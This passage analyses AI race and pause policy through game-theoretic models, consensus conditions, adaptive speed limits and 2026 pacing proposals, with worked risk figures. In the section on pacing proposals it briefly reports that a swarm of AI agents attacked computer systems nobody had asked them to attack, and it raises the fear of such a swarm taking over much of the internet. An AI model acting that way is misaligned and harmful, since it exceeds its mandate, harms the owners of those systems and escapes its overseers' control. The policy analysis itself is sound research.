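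Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, analyse both possibilities. Two countries choose between careful and accelerated development. The first to build AGI gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either accelerates, both pay a shared cost *c*. When only one accelerates, the careful country still has a chance *x* of winning, which is less than one half. Careful development by both is stable if

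(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) < *c*

Suppose *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, so the left side is 16. If the shared cost is 10, the countries face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by accelerating whatever the other does. If the cost is 30, a country that expects its rival to be careful gets 60 by being careful and only 46 by accelerating. But if it expects its rival to accelerate, it loses the 30 either way, so accelerating is better by 16. At a cost of 30, careful development by both countries and a race are therefore both stable.

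The shared cost therefore cancels out here too, but only for a country that expects its rival to race. Tan says the two models apply at different times, and that Abraham and colleagues describe the choice before a race begins. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) also treats the problem as one of trust, not as a prisoner's dilemma.

Agreement may be easier while AGI is still far off. Abraham and colleagues extend their model to repeated rounds in which AGI may or may not arrive, and the countries earn returns from lesser AI in the meantime. In the case with a shared cost of 10, accelerating gains a country 6 overall. With a 10 percent chance of AGI arriving in each round, careful development is stable if it earns at least 0.7 more per round than accelerating. With a 50 percent chance, it must earn at least 6 more per round.

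### A frontrunner that pauses alone

A country may also pause while its rival races. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model a frontrunner and a laggard. Each chooses either to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if it wins, or to pause and make its AI safe. Two of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

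Suppose the prize is winner-takes-all, technological uncertainty is at the paper's lower level, and the frontrunner would win 90 percent of the time if both countries raced. Pausing alone lowers that chance to 67 percent, but it also reduces the risk of catastrophe from 15 to 5 percent. The frontrunner should pause even if the laggard races, provided the harm from a catastrophe would be at least about as large as the value of the prize. The laggard should keep racing unless that harm would be about 3.7 times the value of the prize. The harm affects each country's choice in this model because a country that pauses may still win, and its AI would then be safe.

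In this kind of pause, as Bostrom describes it, a leading developer uses up its lead. How long the pause can last depends on how fast the rival progresses. A developer six months ahead can stop for six months, or work at half speed for a year, before a rival moving at the leader's original pace catches up.

The frontrunner may have reason to resume much sooner. If the harm from a catastrophe would be twice the value of the prize, the formulas of Roussel and colleagues imply that the frontrunner should pause when its chance of winning a race is 90 percent, but race once that chance falls below about 85 percent. By then it would have used up only about a fifth of its lead. This is a rough guide, because the model allows only one decision and doesn't track a shrinking lead. If the frontrunner used up its whole lead, the two sides would be level, and neither should pause alone unless the harm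 from a catastrophe would be about nine times the value of the prize.

### What rivalry means for bans and pauses

An enforced pause can help even if the race resumes the day it ends. In the example based on Tan's model, a ten-year pause with continued safety research would lower the risk at deployment from 80 to 37 percent. With a loss of 150, the leader's expected loss from deploying would fall from 120 to 34. The pause would have to last about 22 years for the two countries together to expect a gain.

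A voluntary pause with a known end date is much weaker. If both countries expect a race to start on that date, each will want to deploy slightly before the other, which pushes deployment earlier and earlier. Abraham and colleagues cite a similar result for a prisoner's dilemma repeated a known number of times. Cooperation fails in the last round, so nobody has a reason to cooperate in the round before, and so on back to the first. If nobody knows which round will be the last, patient players can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who breaks it. This favours a restriction without a fixed end date, although a date does less harm if both sides consider the shared danger large enough to make restraint stable.

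Monitoring can help, but its effect may change as the technology advances. Tan expects a country to take more time over safety if it sees that its rival is years from deployment, but it may rush out an unsafe system if it sees that the rival is close. Tan therefore recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize.

A known end date also gives companies a reason to stockpile equipment during the pause, and each has to keep up with the others' preparations. If the computing power available for training doubled every year, a three-year pause could end with a single eightfold jump instead of three yearly doublings. Bostrom points out that people would also have missed the chance to learn from weaker systems and adapt to them.

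A standing ban probably weakens this incentive, because companies can't be sure when they will use what they build. With the invented error rates used earlier, the pause ends at its review 69 percent of the time and the ban 37 percent. To break even, a company that spends 10 on preparation would need to gain at least 14.5 from being ready when the pause ended, or 27 from being ready when the ban ended. If companies expected the ban to be repealed early, they would prepare for that.

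The longer a restriction lasts, the more likely it is that enforcement will fail at some point. If there were a 3 percent chance each year that someone would secretly build the technology, the total risk would be about 9 percent over three years and 60 percent over thirty. The yearly chance could also rise. Bostrom warns that a pause might last until dangerous models can run on consumer hardware, where no government could control them.

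Governments can also restrict the preparations themselves, as the Yudkowsky–Soares treaty would, whether or not the restriction has an end date. A country that had to give up its AI chips before leaving the treaty would need to replace them before it could race, which would give other countries time to respond.

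## Ending a restriction by date, by test or by degrees

A known end date can set off a race, while a ban without one may outlast its purpose. A government can instead keep a restriction until the technology passes a test, or loosen it in steps as evidence comes in.

### Waiting for scientific consensus and public support

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter, called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its *Prominent scientists faith leaders policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* states that the prohibition should not be lifted until there is both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. More than 50,000 people had signed the call, including five Nobel laureates and political figures from both left and right, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety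 Newsletter 65*.

The statement doesn't specify who would decide whether its conditions are met, how many scientists make a consensus, or which country's public has to agree. These omissions are understandable in a single sentence written to gather signatures, but a law would have to specify them, and small differences in wording could decide whether the prohibition ever ended.

Suppose 100 experts judge the technology independently, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If a consensus means two thirds of them, a safe technology would almost always pass and a dangerous one almost never would. A safe technology would pass about 56 percent of the time if a consensus means 80 percent of them, and less than 1 percent of the time if it means 90 percent. Real experts share some of their mistakes, so a two-thirds rule would be less reliable than this calculation suggests.

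The scientific condition is also hard to meet because it concerns a system that nobody has built. Barnett and Scher think the field lacks even a theoretical roadmap to justified confidence in safety. Under the 2025 statement, scientists must agree that development will be safe. They might find it easier to agree on precautions, as they did at Asilomar without first settling how dangerous the experiments were.

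Public support is a different kind of condition because it concerns consent more than evidence. In *The perpetual technological cage*, one signatory argues that unless superintelligence is developed under a global consensus, everyone will share the risks but not the benefits. Safety research can't resolve that objection, though an agreement to share the gains might. The Swiss crop moratorium shows that one condition can be met without the other, since it continued after research had found no special environmental risks. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, thezvi reports that the organisers' own polling found 64 percent of people agreed with the statement and 5 percent supported the status quo. Opinion would probably have to change a lot before the condition of public support was met.

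Requiring both conditions makes a ban on a safe technology more likely to stay in place. In the worked example, a ban is better than immediate release only if it has more than a 50 percent chance of ending when the technology is safe. If each condition had a 70 percent chance of being met for a safe technology, and the two were independent, the chance of meeting both would be 49 percent. It would be closer to 70 percent if the public tended to follow the scientists.

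The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would use a test to start a restriction, not to end one. It proposes setting thresholds for the kinds of automated AI research that are likely to pose severe risks. If developers crossed a threshold, the government would encourage them to move resources to other work, such as new applications of AI. When the evidence is unclear, this rule would let development continue, whereas the 2025 statement would keep it stopped.

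### Raising a limit as evidence comes in

Passing a test usually lifts a restriction all at once. Koh and Sanguanmoo study a rule that lifts it gradually, which they call an adaptive speed limit. A regulator caps the scale of a technology at each date and moves the cap as evidence arrives. Pauses and bans are special cases in which the cap stays at its present level, for a set time under a pause and indefinitely under a ban.

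In their model, a technology is either good or bad, and increasing its scale raises society's gains if it is good and its losses if it is bad. Nobody can reduce the scale afterwards. People learn which it is as time passes and from using the technology, and the firm knows at least as much as the regulator. If society's payoff is *v*, the firm's is *g*(*v*), where *g* is an increasing convex function. The convexity makes the firm more willing to take risks than society is. It can arise either because others bear part of the harm or because the firm captures an unusually large share of the gains.

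To set the cap, the regulator works out how fast it would expand the technology if it ran the technology itself. That means choosing scales *ℓ*₁, *ℓ*₂ and so on, none smaller than the one before, to maximise

E[Σ *β*^(*t* − 1) × *v*(*ℓ*ₜ)]

where *β* is the discount factor and each choice can depend only on the evidence the regulator has by then. The resulting path becomes the cap.

The version of the worked example with partial release shows what such a path can look like. The government allows a share *x* of full use in period one and can later expand use but not reduce it. Suppose waiting alone has a 40 percent chance of revealing the truth by period two, and use independently reveals it with probability *x*. The expected value is then

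43 + 19*x* − 27*x*²

The best cap in the first period is about 35 percent of full use, which has a value of 46.3, compared with 43 for a complete pause and 35 for full release. In the second period, the cap rises to 100 percent unless the news is bad, in which case it stays at 35 percent. If waiting had more than about a 61 percent chance of revealing the truth, a complete pause would be the best choice in the first period.

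Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the regulator doesn't know what the firm has learned or how little it cares about harm, no rule gives society a better worst-case result than the speed limit. If the firm knows nothing the regulator doesn't, no rule can do better than the regulator running the technology itself, so that result is the most any rule can guarantee. The speed limit always achieves at least as much, because when a firm that likes risk more than society does still stays below the cap, its reasons for caution apply even more strongly to society.

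In the example, if there were no rule, a firm that ignored the harm would release the technology fully, leaving society with 35. Under the cap, society can expect 46.3. If the firm bore half of the harm and knew from the start whether the technology was dangerous, it would voluntarily hold back a dangerous one, and society could expect about 72.

"Worst case" here refers to the firm, not to the technology. The regulator still has to estimate how likely the technology is to be bad, and it will set the wrong cap if that estimate is wrong. The guarantee also doesn't rule out a catastrophe. In the example, there is about a 12 percent chance that the technology is dangerous, nobody finds out in time, and the regulator allows full use in period two.

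Koh and Sanguanmoo describe three ways a regulator might come to want to drop a rule it has announced. The firm may change its behaviour to influence the next version of the rule. The regulator may learn enough about the firm to rule out the cases that justified the original design. Or, once the technology has reached a larger scale, the regulator may have no reason to follow through.

When the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the adaptive speed limit is provably the only rule that both gives the full guarantee and avoids these problems. Every rule with the guarantee has to impose the same cap, so these rules can differ only in what firms pay or receive below it. A regulator that had promised subsidies for expanding up to the cap would later prefer to remove them, because without them a firm with private bad news would be more likely to stop early. A plain cap avoids this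 problem because it involves no payments below the cap.

This answers one objection to policies that depend on future officials, but only for the kind of regulator Koh and Sanguanmoo assume, one who pursues society's interest, discounts the future at a constant rate and can enforce the cap. Officials who put too much weight on this year's costs could still keep postponing an increase in the cap, and a regulator too close to the industry could raise it too quickly. The model also has only one firm, so no competitor can overtake it while it waits. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them.

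The result still holds if delay makes a technology safer, for instance by giving researchers time to develop safeguards. Koh and Sanguanmoo model this by letting a bad technology become good over time, perhaps more slowly at larger scales.

### Proposals to pace AI

Several proposals from 2026 would slow AI development without stopping it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, gave two reasons for this in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over much of the internet.

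Amodei believes that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for safety research. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers about the dangers of stronger ones. He compares doing safety research on them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the value of a delay depends heavily on when it begins, as Bostrom also believes. But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects stopping or pausing AI altogether as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

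In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* set out four options for the US government:

- **A temporary pause.** Companies would stop improving their most advanced models and could use all their computing power to serve customers. This would be a stopgap until another rule was ready.
- **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies might have to devote 70 percent to outside customers and 25 percent to safety research. They would have to publish the safety work, so they would gain little by disguising other research as safety research.
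- **A lag.** Companies could use AI to help with AI research only if its training had finished at least, say, nine months earlier.
- **A limit on risk.** Outside assessors with the same access as employees would estimate the danger from each company. The government might require it to stay below a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month.

The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best option if assessors can apply it well. Most of the extra time gained from fixed shares of computing power comes while AI is still relatively weak, but the project thinks time is most valuable later, when AI is more dangerous and more useful for safety research. A risk limit also rewards companies for safer designs as well as slower progress. However, companies would press the assessors for favourable estimates, and a government could use a subjective judgement to punish a company it disliked.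 Cheating on shares of computing power would be easier to prove.

A monthly limit can also allow a high total risk. If three companies each ran a 1 percent risk every month, the chance of catastrophe would be about 42 percent over 18 months and about 60 percent over 30 months. The total stays low only if companies usually remain well below the limit or the dangerous period is short.

Anthropic has adopted some limits voluntarily. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), it will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. The company also postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, and plans to extend the delay if its progress on safety and security is unsatisfactory. This delay combines a date with a test, but Anthropic, which wants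 to train the model, decides whether the test has been met.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) makes a similar objection to Amodei's first essay. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race that Amodei wanted to slow. Amodei's plan does include outside checks. Evaluators would work inside each company to verify that it kept its safety commitments, and governments would help coordinate limits on the pace of progress. Evaluators can expose a broken promise, but a company's promises may still be too weak, so who sets the limits matters as much as the checking.

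### Can a government limit both risk and delay?

A government may want to promise that the monthly risk will stay below a ceiling and that development will fall no more than a year behind. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines whether a government can keep both promises when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

In the paper's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The deadline allows 12 extra months, for a total of 30. The ceiling on the combined hazard from three companies is just under 5 percent a month. Without any safety knowledge, the most advanced model would have a hazard about 57 times as high.

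Safety research has to reduce the hazard by that factor, which means cutting it in half about 5.8 times. If companies put all their computing power into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. More generally, the minimum time in months is

ln(57)/(0.236 × *a*) ≈ 17.2/*a*

where *a* is the productivity of safety research relative to the scenario's estimate and 0.236 is the fastest monthly growth in safety knowledge at that estimate. At *a* = 1, meeting the ceiling takes at least 17.2 months of full safety effort, which fits within the 30-month limit. If *a* is below about 0.57, no policy can keep both promises.

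Even 0.57 might not be enough, because the companies also need computing power to develop the models. The paper describes a plan that works if *a* is at least 0.69. For the first 12 months, companies do only safety research. They then do the development they would have done at full speed, but a year later. Since computing power quadruples in a year, this takes only an eighth of their computing power instead of half, and they use the rest for more safety research.

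At a productivity of 0.69, this plan leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent in the scenario's full-speed case. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. If the government could be sure that *a* was at least 1, it could keep both promises with only 7.5 months of initial safety research and a five-year loss of 4.1 percent. Evidence about how well safety research works is therefore valuable even if it doesn't make any AI system safer.

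These numbers follow from the AI Futures Project's judgements and are not measurements. Even the estimate of how productive safety research is comes from the project's guess that regulation based on risk assessments could lower the risk to 40 percent. The paper treats that reduction as the effect of a 12-month pause. The project offered its risk figures only as an example, and surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5 to 10 percent.

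The scenario also assumes that companies obey the rules, that assessors can measure the hazard, and that what researchers learn from early models still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge became useless as AI advanced, the plan would work only if safety research were more productive than estimated in the scenario.

### What each ending leaves uncertain

The scenario can also show how a set date and a risk ceiling respond to disappointing safety research. In the next table, the pause comes at the start and moves capability research's computing power to safety research, then development resumes along its original path. The pause figures follow from the paper's formulas, and the last column comes from its simulations of the ceiling.

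| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe with a 12-month pause | Delay under the monthly ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| As estimated | 15% | 12 months |
| Half the estimate | 38% | 25 months |
| A quarter of the estimate | 56% | 52 months |

With a set date, people know how long they will wait but not how dangerous the technology will be when the wait ends. A ceiling limits the monthly risk to a known level, but people can't tell how long it will delay them. With the 12-month pause, the hazard would exceed the ceiling near the end of development, even in the first row.

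Other ways of slowing down can also increase the danger, as a pause can if nothing is learned during it. If safety research achieved nothing, the minimum shares of computing power would raise the chance of catastrophe in the scenario by about 5 percentage points, and the 21-month lag in the paper's comparison would raise it by about 17 points. The AI Futures Project suggests a shorter lag of nine months.

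In the same scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level removes about 8 percent of later hazard. At that rate, Anthropic's waiting periods would remove roughly 4 percent for 14 days and 16 to 22 percent for 60 to 90 days. These estimates assume that work on more capable models stops completely during the wait. Anthropic can continue that work with its older models, so the real effect is probably smaller.

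An adaptive speed limit lets both the final risk and the length of the delay depend on the evidence, which is an advantage if the regulator interprets the evidence well. It also gives the regulator more to decide than an end date or a test does.

| Ending | What people know in advance | What remains uncertain | What depends on the judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set date | How long the restriction lasts unless someone renews it | The risk when it ends | Whether to renew |
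| Test | The standard the technology must meet | How long that will take, or whether it will ever happen | Whether the technology has passed |
| Degrees | How the regulator will set the cap | Both the risk and the delay | Every change in the cap |

The AI Futures Project would rely less on a single judge by taking a weighted average of several assessors' estimates, with the same weights for every company. If the assessors' errors were independent and equally large, averaging four estimates would halve the typical error. The error would shrink much less if all four assessors relied on the same tests or the same information from the company.

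A government can combine a test with a deadline, but it should decide in advance what happens if the technology hasn't passed the test by then. If the restriction stays in place, it is a conditional ban and may last much longer than people expected. If it ends anyway, it is a pause, and the technology will be released without having met the standard meant to show that it was safe.
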